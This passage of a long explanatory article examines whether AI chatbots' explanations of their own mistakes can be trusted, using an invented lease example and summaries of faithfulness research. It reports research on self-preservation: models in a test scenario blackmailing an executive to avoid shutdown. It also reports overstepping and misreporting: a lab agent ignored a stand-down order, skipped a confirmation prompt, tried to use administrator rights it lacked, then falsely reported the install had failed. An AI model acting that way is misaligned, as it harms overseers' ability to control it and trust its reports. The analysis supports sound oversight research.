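| Probe with a second model | The same, plus the activations of another model reading the answer | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

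Among detectors that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at catching inconsistent errors, but it did no better than guessing on self-consistent ones. This failure follows almost by definition, because self-consistent errors have an entropy at or near 0. Some correct answers vary a little and score higher, so in several cases the detector rated the errors as more trustworthy than the correct answers.

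The second model helped because different models tend to differ in which errors they repeat consistently. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6 per cent of cases. Llama 70B is much larger and may have been able to answer more of the questions, but a second model is still a sensible check for factual questions. It is less useful for explanations, since another model reading the same lease also tends to give clause 9 as the reason.

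Later studies suggest that the way companies train chatbots makes their errors more consistent. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and to the assistants that companies had trained from them. Wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95 per cent were 10 to 35 times as common in the assistants as in the base models. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question the assistants had got wrong in this way, the same invented name came back every time for 68.4 per cent of the errors. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the assistants.

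The last figure is hard to reconcile with the results of Farquhar and colleagues, who got between 0.78 and 0.81 from models also given assistant training, including an earlier Mistral model the same size as one of Huang's. Sampling temperature may explain some of the gap, since Huang and colleagues used 0.7 and Farquhar and colleagues used 1. Assistant training probably makes fixed errors more common, but it is unsettled how much it weakens the detector in general.

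Reasoning before answering seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without a chain of thought. Switching the reasoning on or off leaves the parameters unchanged, so any difference in the answers comes from the reasoning. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. Althoubi then measured how likely it was that two wrong answers to the same problem would match:

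C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and nₐ is the number of those that were a given answer a. If a model got a problem wrong five times, answering "12" four times and "15" once, C would be (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4), or 0.6.

Across five sets of problems and two model sizes, C was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's C rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent on average. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer errors, but resampling will expose a smaller share of those that remain. These were errors in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and it is an open question whether explanations become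 more uniform in the same way.

Agreement can also come from factors unrelated to the content. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 per cent of the time on difficult science questions where more than 80 per cent of its answers agreed. The figure is rough because the data came from students on a graduate course, who did not record the exact model version. When Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50 to 29 per cent, so some of the agreement had evidently depended on an option's position in the list. Repeated explanations could similarly point to a clause in a lease because it stands out.

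Consistency is also a poor reason for the tenant to choose a chatbot. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that applied medical concepts more consistently were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes, after accounting for their medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where it would make those mistakes.

### Repeatable self-descriptions that do not match behaviour

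The studies of repeated errors examine answers to factual questions. Questionnaires are closer to self-explanations because the model describes itself. Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability (whether it gives the same result on repeated use) and its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

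Language models are often not even reliable. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) collects examples in which trivial changes altered the results. On one test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to 0 when the object in the story was on a box instead of in it. Other models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts.

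Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire that passes the reliability test. Its 300 items concern things chatbots are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras put each item to 25 models 30 times, each time in a new conversation, derived five traits from the replies, and compared each model's scores from the first 15 runs with those from the last 15. The correlation between the two halves was at least 0.965 for every trait, where 1 would mean that they ranked and spaced the models identically.

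To test whether the models' self-descriptions were valid, he collected 2,500 replies from the same models to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlation between how the models described themselves and how people rated them averaged 0.09, and for caution it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less cautious than the average model, but the raters put it far above average.

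Unreliable raters could have produced a low correlation by themselves, but Contreras estimated that correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible despite the raters' inconsistency. The raters also agreed moderately well (0.51) with three AI models that judged the same behaviour. Wordiness was the one partial exception to the low correlations, at 0.40, but even there a model's description of itself was a poor guide to how many words it wrote. The individual correlations are imprecise because there were only 25 models and 20 everyday requests, though the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the average was still only 0.18.

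One of his results is relevant to asking a second chatbot to confirm the first. On a trait he calls responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings and at 0.18 with the human ones, a difference that was barely statistically significant. A researcher who had used only AI judges would have thought the self-descriptions fairly accurate.

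In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) found similar stability in what models say about having an inner life. Across 41 models, questionnaire scores correlated at 0.93 with those from eight months earlier. Three versions of the questionnaire with no shared wording also agreed well with one another, at 0.84, so these self-descriptions stayed stable when the questions were repeated or reworded.

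The researchers trace much of this stability to training. They compared 67 base models with the assistants made from them, and in 62 pairs the assistant described itself more warmly and richly. The models least likely to report distress agreed with statements expressing distress more than twice as much when instructed to answer as a typical person. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about whether the answers carry over to behaviour outside the questionnaire.

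Both studies concern general descriptions, such as "I tend to give more detail than the user asked for", while the tenant's question concerns a single answer. But the studies show that a model's training can lead it to describe itself consistently in ways that reveal little about what it does. A chatbot could just as consistently blame its mistakes on mixing up similar passages.

### What agreement does to a belief

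Bayes' rule shows how far agreement should change the tenant's mind. She needs a starting belief that the reason is right, the probability that a right reason would repeat in all of her retries, and the probability that a wrong one would:

P(right | agree) = P(agree | right) P(right) / [P(agree | right) P(right) + P(agree | wrong) P(wrong)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that she starts out 50 per cent confident that an explanation is right, and that right explanations repeat five times out of five in 80 per cent of cases and wrong ones in 50 per cent. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong explanations, 80 of the right ones and 50 of the wrong ones would repeat all five times. Of the 130 that repeat, 80 are right, so agreement raises her confidence from 50 to 62 per cent. Of the 70 that do not, 20 are right, so disagreement lowers it to 29 per cent.

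Disagreement changes her estimate more than agreement does, because wrong explanations fail to repeat 2.5 times as often as right ones (50 against 20), while right explanations repeat only 1.6 times as often as wrong ones (80 against 50). Even so, disagreement leaves a 29 per cent chance that the explanation is right, which is far from refuting it. That figure is too low if she groups answers strictly and counts "clause 9" and "the usual period" as disagreeing, since they can both be true.

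The result depends on how often wrong reasons repeat. If they repeat in 80 per cent of cases, as often as right ones, 160 of the 200 explanations repeat and 80 of those are right, so her belief stays at 50 per cent whether or not the replies agree. If wrong reasons repeat in 95 per cent of cases, agreement lowers her belief to 46 per cent.

Collecting more replies does not necessarily help either. Suppose that 50 of the 100 wrong explanations come up every time, while the other 50 always vary within five retries. Suppose also that each right explanation has a small chance of varying on each retry, so that about 80 of the 100 stay the same through five retries, 64 through ten and 41 through twenty. An explanation that never varies then has a 62 per cent chance of being right after five retries, 56 per cent after ten and 45 per cent after twenty. With enough retries, perfect agreement would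 be a sign of a stock answer.

None of the detector studies measured how often right and wrong self-explanations repeat, so the tenant has no figures to put into the formula. But there is reason to expect the two rates to be equal in her case. If the chatbot has no information about what produced the "30", its explanations depend only on the text in its context and its general training, which are the same whether or not clause 9 was the cause. It would then cite clause 9 just as often either way, and she could not find out whether clause 9 was the cause however many times she asked.

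Explanations probably agree most when the text offers one obvious cause, and obvious causes are often the real ones, so agreement may carry some information. But that information comes from the lease and belongs in her starting belief. If she also counts the chatbot's repetitions, she uses the same evidence twice.

If the chatbot has some access to the cause, for instance through reasoning still in its context, its explanations could favour clause 9 more strongly when clause 9 was responsible. Agreement among them would then be some evidence that clause 9 was the cause. But the invented comparison with other sessions showed no sign of such access, so she has no reason to change her starting belief. For that, she needs an observation that is more likely under one cause than another, and she could get one by changing the lease.

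## Changing the stated reason and running the task again

If clause 9 caused the mistake, the chatbot should make it less often when the lease has no clause 9. A counterfactual test checks predictions like this one. The user changes or removes the supposed cause, runs the original task again many times, and compares how often the error appears with and without the change. She counts only the answers to the task and ignores any new explanations, because she needed the original explanation only to decide what to change.

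### Twenty runs with clause 9 and twenty without

In the invented example, the tenant opens a new chat with memory switched off, pastes in the whole lease and asks her original question about notice. She regenerates the answer until she has 20 and counts how many say 30 days. Then she does the same in another new chat with clause 9 deleted. She needs new chats because text such as "30 days" or the clause 9 story could steer the later answers. The effect of the clause is the difference between two error rates:

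D = P(30 days | clause 9 in the lease) − P(30 days | clause 9 deleted)

When she retried the original answer earlier, only three in ten attempts were wrong. The test is easier to follow with a more frequent error, so suppose the chatbot had said 30 days in 14 of 20 runs with the full lease.

If the chatbot still says 30 days in 13 of 20 runs without clause 9, the explanation fails, because the chatbot makes almost as many mistakes with no parking clause to mix up. With 20 runs in each condition, the true drop in the error rate could still be as large as about 30 percentage points, so she can rule out clause 9 as the cause of most of the errors, but not as a minor contributor.

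If the error falls to 2 of 20, D is 60 points, and this supports the explanation. If the clause made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one of 4,000 such comparisons.

*Would this change your answer?* reports a similar real case. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the mistake, and neutral ones such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

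The researchers built software that finds odd behaviour in replies to real users' prompts and runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each case, at a cost of roughly $1 to $2. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as leaving it unchanged if it moved the rate by at most 15. They left edits with results in between unlabelled. By these cut-offs, the fall from 14 to 2 in the tenant's case would count as a change, and the fall from 14 to 13 would not.

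### How an edit can mislead

Deleting clause 9 removes a possible source of confusion, but it also shortens the lease, renumbers the later clauses, and leaves clause 4 as the only clause about notice. If the error disappears, one of these side effects might be responsible. The tenant can check by deleting an unrelated clause of similar length, such as one about pets. If that also removes the error, something other than the content of clause 9 made the difference.

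Some behaviour changes after almost any edit to the prompt. The researchers behind the randomNum case mention a story whose main character's name changed from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor edits. They used AI judges to filter out unstable cases like this, along with edits that changed several things at once.

A smaller edit usually gives a clearer result. If the tenant leaves clause 9 in place and changes its 30 days to 45, the clause numbers and the length of the lease stay the same. If the chatbot then wrongly answers "45 days", the mistake almost certainly came from clause 9, because that figure is rare in leases.

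Changing clause 9 also helps when the error has several causes. Suppose clause 9 and the usual notice period are each enough to produce "30 days". The tenant cannot delete the usual period, because the chatbot learned it in training. If she deleted clause 9, the error would remain about as common, and she would wrongly conclude that the clause had no influence. If she changed it to 45 days instead, the wrong answers might split between 30 and 45, which would reveal both causes.

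Causes can also depend on each other. Clause 9 might mislead the chatbot only because clause 4 is hard to read. Rewording either clause would then remove the error, and an explanation that cites only clause 9 would be true but incomplete.

These invented results would support the chatbot's explanation strongly:

| Version of the lease, 20 runs each | "60 days" | "30 days" | "45 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
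| Original | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Clause 9 deleted | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Clause 9 changed to 45 days | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Pet clause deleted | 7 | 13 | 0 |

Too few runs can make a useless edit look effective. The chatbot might err in three of ten runs with the full lease and in none of ten without clause 9. Even if removing the clause had no effect, three errors spread at random over the 20 runs would all fall in the ten with the full lease about one time in ten. A rare error therefore takes many more runs to test than a common one.

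### Asking the model what change would matter

If the tenant doesn't have a cause that she can easily edit, she could ask the chatbot what change to the lease would have led it to answer 60 days, make that change, and run the task again. Researchers call the chatbot's proposal a counterfactual self-explanation.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy developed an early version of this check in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024). As Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) describe it in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, the model classifies a text and then either lists the words that mattered, blanks them out, or rewrites the text so that its answer would change. A separate session classifies the edited text, and the explanation passes if the answer changes. To test listed words, the researchers replaced them with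 "REDACTED" instead of deleting them, which kept the sentences grammatical.

Madsen and his co-authors tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models and concluded that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the data, according to *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024). In an example from Randl's own study, Llama 3 8B called a film review negative. When asked for a version that would change its verdict, it replaced "Alas, these are only hints" with "And indeed, these are more than just hints". Randl and his co-authors found that such rewrites could be faithful and close to the original, but that each one needed checking.

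In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know how much the input must change to switch their answer. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, made yes-or-no predictions from a few facts, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned over $50,000. The researchers ran each model on every possible combination of facts, so they knew exactly where its answer switched.

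When asked for any change that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always proposed one that worked. On the income task, the average success rate was 97.14 per cent. But the changes were often far larger than necessary. When o3 had to alter a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, in 46 per cent of cases it proposed the largest house the data allowed, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such a change reveals almost nothing about what kept the original prediction low.

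When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36.30 per cent, as most proposals were now too small to change the answer. Randomness does not explain the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, since 91.4 per cent of its failed proposals failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. More capable models were not clearly better, and extra reasoning did not seem to help.

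Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about model size in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each model had to change its own classification of a text by editing the text as little as possible. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 points in the success rate, after accounting for the task, the model family and the wording of the request.

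Differences in the models and tasks may explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Kalyvas and his co-authors compared models within two families and included very small ones, while all seven models in the 2025 study had at least 27 billion parameters or were commercial products. Size may matter a great deal among small models and less among large ones. The tasks also differed. A model can often reverse a film review's sentiment by swapping a few emotional words, but finding the exact age at which its income prediction changes requires precise knowledge of its own behaviour.

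In Kalyvas's results, telling models to identify the key evidence before editing it made the edits smaller and closer to human judgements of the evidence, but the edits changed the models' answers less often. A neat proposal such as "make clause 4 say 'flat' in bold" is therefore worth trying, but the tenant should judge it by its effect on the error rate, not by how neat it looks.

### Rerunning a chain of thought from the middle

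A reasoning model may write a reason before it acts. Unlike an answer to a later "why" question, this reason comes early enough to influence the action, but it may still have no effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested stated reasons by rerunning chains of thought from chosen sentences.

The researchers used a scenario from earlier work in which a model manages a fictional company's email. From the emails, the model learns that the company will shut it down that afternoon and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model sometimes threatens to expose him, and its reasoning before the threat sometimes includes lines such as "My primary goal is survival." They wanted to know whether those lines contributed to the threat.

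They tested four reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Llama model adapted by Nvidia, and DeepSeek-R1. For each model they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. They cut each chain just before every sentence in turn and had the model continue from each cut 100 times. An AI judge sorted the final replies into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

The researchers then compared the replies that followed when the model wrote something different at that point with those that followed the original sentence. They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

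KL = Σ P(k) ln [P(k) / Q(k)]

Here P(k) is the share of replies of type k without the sentence, and Q(k) is the share with it. The KL divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. With only two types of reply, blackmail and everything else, a change in the blackmail rate from 50 to 52 per cent gives a divergence of about 0.001, and a change from 50 to 54 per cent gives about 0.003. In the invented lease example, where the error rate falls from 70 to 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.79.

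Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning once is not enough to test its importance, because the model often writes the same idea a few sentences later. When Macar and his co-authors tested sentences this way, all kinds seemed about equally important. They therefore also counted how many rounds of rerunning it took before an idea stopped reappearing, and measured importance using only reruns in which the idea never returned.

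Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, which took about one to four rounds. Their effect on the outcome was only about 0.001 to 0.003, so the models chose blackmail about as often without them. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to email the executive about his affair, had a larger effect. The researchers suggest that the self-preservation sentences were closer to rationalisations than causes.

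They also call this a null finding and do not claim to have settled whether self-preservation drives current models. The test removed sentences about survival, but the threat of shutdown remained in the emails, and a model could respond to that threat without writing about it. Removing the threat from the emails would test the motive more directly. All the chains came from one scenario and had already ended in blackmail.

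In another experiment from the study, the researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote by hand, or copied from another model or another chain, had effects close to zero. When they instead reran the model until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some targets blackmail stopped entirely. A model may ignore or quickly overrule text that does not fit what it was writing, so a clumsy edit can make a real cause appear to have no effect. In the tenant example, inserting "ignore clause 9" into the lease would be a less natural edit than removing the clause.

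Ordinary users cannot run this kind of test because it requires control over the model's reasoning text. It also takes a lot of computing power, which Macar and his co-authors name as the method's main limitation.

### Hints and names that the reasoning leaves out

In the blackmail experiment, the models stated a reason that had little effect. Something can also affect the answer without appearing in the explanation, which is harder for a user to notice because she has no stated cause to remove.

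Researchers test a chatbot's stated reasons by planting a hint, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, and checking whether the answer changes when they remove it. An early, influential paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), found that models often gave convincing reasons that didn't mention the hint.

Macar and his co-authors studied how a hint can influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 questions with and without a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of replies giving the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted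 answer and never mentioned the professor.

They then copied the first sentence of that chain into a version of the question without the hint, had the model finish the answer 100 times, and recorded the results. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The researchers call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen the hint.

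This is another reason for the tenant to start from scratch. If she deleted clause 9 but left the chatbot's earlier reasoning in the context, the clause could still influence the answer through that reasoning.

In a further experiment by Macar and his co-authors, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers kept each résumé the same and changed only the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. They picked eight prompts on which the model's decision varied from run to run and generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name. They then sorted similar sentences into clusters and measured each cluster's effect:

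Effect = average of [P(yes | reasoning up to and including the sentence) − P(yes | reasoning before it)]

Sentences calling the candidate overqualified were among the most common of those that pushed strongly towards "no". When the researchers compared Black women's names with White men's, the name's effect on how often the model wrote a sentence was weakly correlated (0.25) with that sentence's effect on the decision. In a separate analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the name's effect, but this was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

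A stated reason can therefore be a real cause even when there is another cause behind it. If the model rejects a candidate as overqualified, removing that reason from its explanation may well change the decision, so the reason passes the test. But the candidate's name may have made the model more likely to think of that reason. Only changing the name and running the whole task again would reveal this.

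### Predicting the model from its explanation

A counterfactual test checks one explanation. To judge many, researchers often test whether reading an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but if the statement is accurate, a reader knows exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the researchers told human participants to predict the "robot's" answer, not to give the answer they believed correct.

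Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the idea to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about health, business, income or moral dilemmas and explained its answers. Five other AI models then predicted how it would answer a similar question with at most two details changed, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers took the similar questions from real datasets, and allowed two details to change so that the test could capture causes that work together. They used 7,000 pairs of questions.

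The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

G = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5 per cent of the time without its explanations and 82.05 per cent with them. The explanations therefore closed 9.55 of the remaining 27.5 points, or about 35 per cent. Across the 18 models, G ranged from 11.0 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. G rose with model size in the Qwen 3 family, but not consistently among the commercial models.

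Explanations thus helped on average, but some misled the predictors. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer, which happened in 5.8 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to either stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved.

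The results also depended heavily on the topic. Explanations closed 42.8 per cent of the gap on diabetes questions and 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas. Explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse on the dilemmas.

The researchers tested whether a model explains itself better than an outsider could by replacing its explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer.

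| Model family | Gap closed by its own explanations (%) | Gap closed by other models' explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

Models' own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, than those from other models that saw the same question and answer. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access. But the other models' explanations still achieved about 90 per cent of the benefit, so most of what made the explanations useful was available without such access.

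The predictors' own weaknesses inflate the gains somewhat. Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted that a small change in the question would change the answer, and the explanations partly corrected this. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Chance variation in the answers lowers the gains, because no explanation can predict it. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always gave the most likely answer would have closed only 77.8 per cent of the gap.

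These are averages over thousands of yes-or-no questions with a few neat facts each. Based on them, the tenant can reasonably use the chatbot's explanation as a first guess about what to edit, but she can't tell from them whether this particular explanation is good or misleading.

### Training models to name real causes

Since researchers can measure whether a named cause matters, they can also train models on the results. Doi and his co-authors tried this with two versions of Tulu 2, an older open model. For each text, they found the word whose removal most reduced the model's probability of giving its original answer:

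I(w) = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text with w blanked out)

They then trained the model to name that word, blank it out, or replace it with one that would change the answer. Across three tasks, three kinds of explanation and two model sizes, the share of explanations that passed the check rose in 15 of 18 combinations. The best result was a rise from 30.3 to 59.5 per cent, but in the other 17 combinations most explanations still failed. One reason is that a single word often doesn't decide the answer. Even the words the researchers had found by direct search reversed the smaller model's answers on short social media posts only about a third of the time.

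In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, the question says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the inserted word is "secretly". The model received a reward if its explanation mentioned a word that had changed the answer, or left out a word that had not.

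The score was the correlation between whether the inserted word mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. On questions like those used in training, it rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. When the researchers instead trained the models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether the word had changed their answer, the models learned to detect the influence but still did not mention it in their explanations.

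The models improved less when the type of cause changed. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.178 on user opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen did not show a similar transfer. The paper also reports scores of up to 0.664 after training on user opinions, but these are hard to interpret because it prints identical figures for both training methods. Cheah and her co-authors also determined before training which words mattered and did not update those labels as the models changed, so some of the gains may reflect models changing their answers to fit the old labels.

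Planted causes may make training look more successful than it is. *Would this change your answer?* cites a study by Hase and Potts (2026) in which one method improved results by 35 points on planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. In the paper's own experiments, models trained to predict the effect of an edit also improved on planted hints that were not in the training data. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. A user who asks "why?" needs that kind of explanation, because she does not yet know which edit to ask about.

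### A right answer that may still be a guess

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model draws on the cause of its answer when it explains that answer. If that is right, a counterfactual test can support an explanation without showing that the model knew why it had made the mistake.

Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The effect of the sentence is a difference like the tenant's:

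flip = P(wrong option | sentence included) − P(wrong option | sentence left out)

Subtracting the second term matters because the models chose the named wrong option in about 22 per cent of cases even without the sentence. Eftekharizadeh reports the sentence's effect for three models, where it raised that share by 63.8 to 68.3 percentage points. But when asked why they chose the option, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

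The part of the computation that writes the explanation may leave out the expert because it never uses that information and makes up a reason from the answer alone. Or it may use the information without mentioning it. The replies would look the same in both cases.

The same uncertainty applies when the explanation names the right cause. If the tenant deletes clause 9 and the error falls from 14 of 20 runs to 2, she knows that clause 9 contributed. But the chatbot may have named it using information from its processing of the "30", or by picking the obvious suspect in the lease, as the sessions that had never made the mistake did.

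Eftekharizadeh tried to settle the question by intervening inside the networks, and found that this evidence can mislead too. In one model, changing the internal pattern that encoded the expert's choice shifted the explanation, which seemed to show that the model was using it. But a pattern produced by the same procedure from scrambled labels caused a shift 61 to 76 percent as large. The fourth model passed the test on one measure, though other explanations for that result are possible. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the models' use of the cause is "not established", which leaves open that they do use it.

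The distinction doesn't affect how the tenant corrects the lease answer, since she has found a cause and can work around it. It matters when the chatbot explains a different mistake, because one correct guess about clause 9 gives her little reason to trust the new explanation. She would have to edit the document and count the answers again to check it.

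## Checking an AI agent's account of a failure

The tenant could run the lease task 80 times because each run produced only text. An AI agent is a model that also acts by using software tools, for example to edit files, send messages or change a database. In a variant of the invented example, the tenant's assistant has access to her email. It reads the lease and sends the landlord 30 days' notice without asking her. When she asks about the notice, the assistant says it tried to send it but the mail server rejected it.

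She can check that claim in her sent folder without asking the assistant anything else. The main advantage of investigating an agent is that its actions usually leave records, while there is usually no record to check its "why" answers against.

Repeating the task is riskier. Regenerating the reply does not unsend the email, and a new run could send another one. Even a harmless rerun would start from different conditions, because the inbox now contains the first notice and perhaps the landlord's response.

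The assistant's story about the mail server also stays in its context, and the assistant may copy it into its notes or messages to other software. Later answers can then build on it. Several of Wu's models resisted false claims better when they could reread their own reasons, and rereading a false first account could similarly lead the assistant to stick to it.

### Three accounts of one installation

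*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a failure at a University of Cincinnati research lab that ran six AI agents. The main agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run almost any command on the lab's computer. Another, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

The main agent recommended installing a new developer tool immediately. The reviewing agent objected, and the head of the lab agreed to wait. The reviewing agent then ordered the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the order. Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for the day's insights. The main agent's reply presented the tool as the solution to that day's technical problems. The head of the lab answered "Continué", meaning "go on". The main agent wrote,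 in Spanish, "With your approval, I will proceed to install", and ran the first command in the same turn.

According to the computer's command log, the agent's first attempt stopped at a confirmation prompt, so it repeated the command with an option that skips the prompt. This installed 107 components and overwrote the registry of the 17 that the lab used. The agent then installed a package for the whole system, twice failed to sign in to the service it needed, and tried to install more software using administrator rights it did not have. After 12 minutes, the head of the lab noticed and told it to stop.

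The agent gave three different accounts of these events.

| When | What prompted the account | The agent's explanation | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 minutes | The head of the lab objected that he had not approved the installation | It had misread "continué" as approval | It mentioned approval and began installing in the same turn |
| After about 18 hours | No question; the agent wrote to the reviewing agent | The installation failed because a necessary program was missing | The 107 components and the system-wide package were installed; the sign-in failed |
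| Later | A structured debrief by the head of the lab | The article had outweighed the order to stand down | The order and the agent's acknowledgement exist, but no record shows how the agent weighed them |

The unprompted report was right that the program was missing and that the agent lacked the rights to install it. But the agent falsely claimed that the installation had failed, and left out the order to stand down. It also asked for a secure way to manage such programs. A lab that relied on this report might have made it easier for the agent to install software.

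The reviewing agent found the system-wide package by listing what was on the computer, and removed it. It missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which a full review of the files found three days later. The command log had covered that installation from the start, but such a log is only useful if someone reads all of it.

Cuadros and Maiga give the command log, configuration files and file review more weight than the agent's debrief, which they use only as secondary context. They call the debrief "a generated narrative", shaped by the questions and by what had happened since. Their timeline and damage assessment would therefore stand even if every explanation the agent gave were false.

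### Whether the debrief supplied its own answer

Cuadros and Maiga still recommend structured questioning after an incident. They argue that an unprompted report may repeat the agent's framing from the incident, as the message about the missing program seemed to do, while the debrief revealed the violation.

One comparison is weak support for this advice, because more than the format changed between the accounts. The agent wrote its unprompted report to another agent, but in the debrief it was answering the person whose instructions it had broken. By then he had told it that he had not approved the installation. After discovering the package, the lab also sent the agent a formal correction and added a zero-tolerance rule on system changes. If the agent saw these before the debrief, they could have led it to describe the installation as a violation regardless of the questions.

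The paper prints excerpts from the agent's debrief answers but not the questions, so a reader cannot tell how leading the questions were. The authors call the failure a "directive weighting error", and the agent described "a critical weighting error in my reasoning". The agent also spoke of its commitment to the chosen path, and the authors compare its behaviour to escalation of commitment, a concept from psychology. The agent may have raised these ideas first, or the questions may have contained them. Either way, the match between the debrief and the analysis is not independent confirmation.

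Some of the wording also looks more like reconstruction than recall. The agent introduced its reasoning about the order with "My flawed logic was likely". It dated the order to "earlier that day", but its account of its reasoning referred to the information available "yesterday". It also claimed that just before the article arrived it had concluded that the lab's systems were "brittle", but in the published log excerpts that word first appears in its reply after the article.

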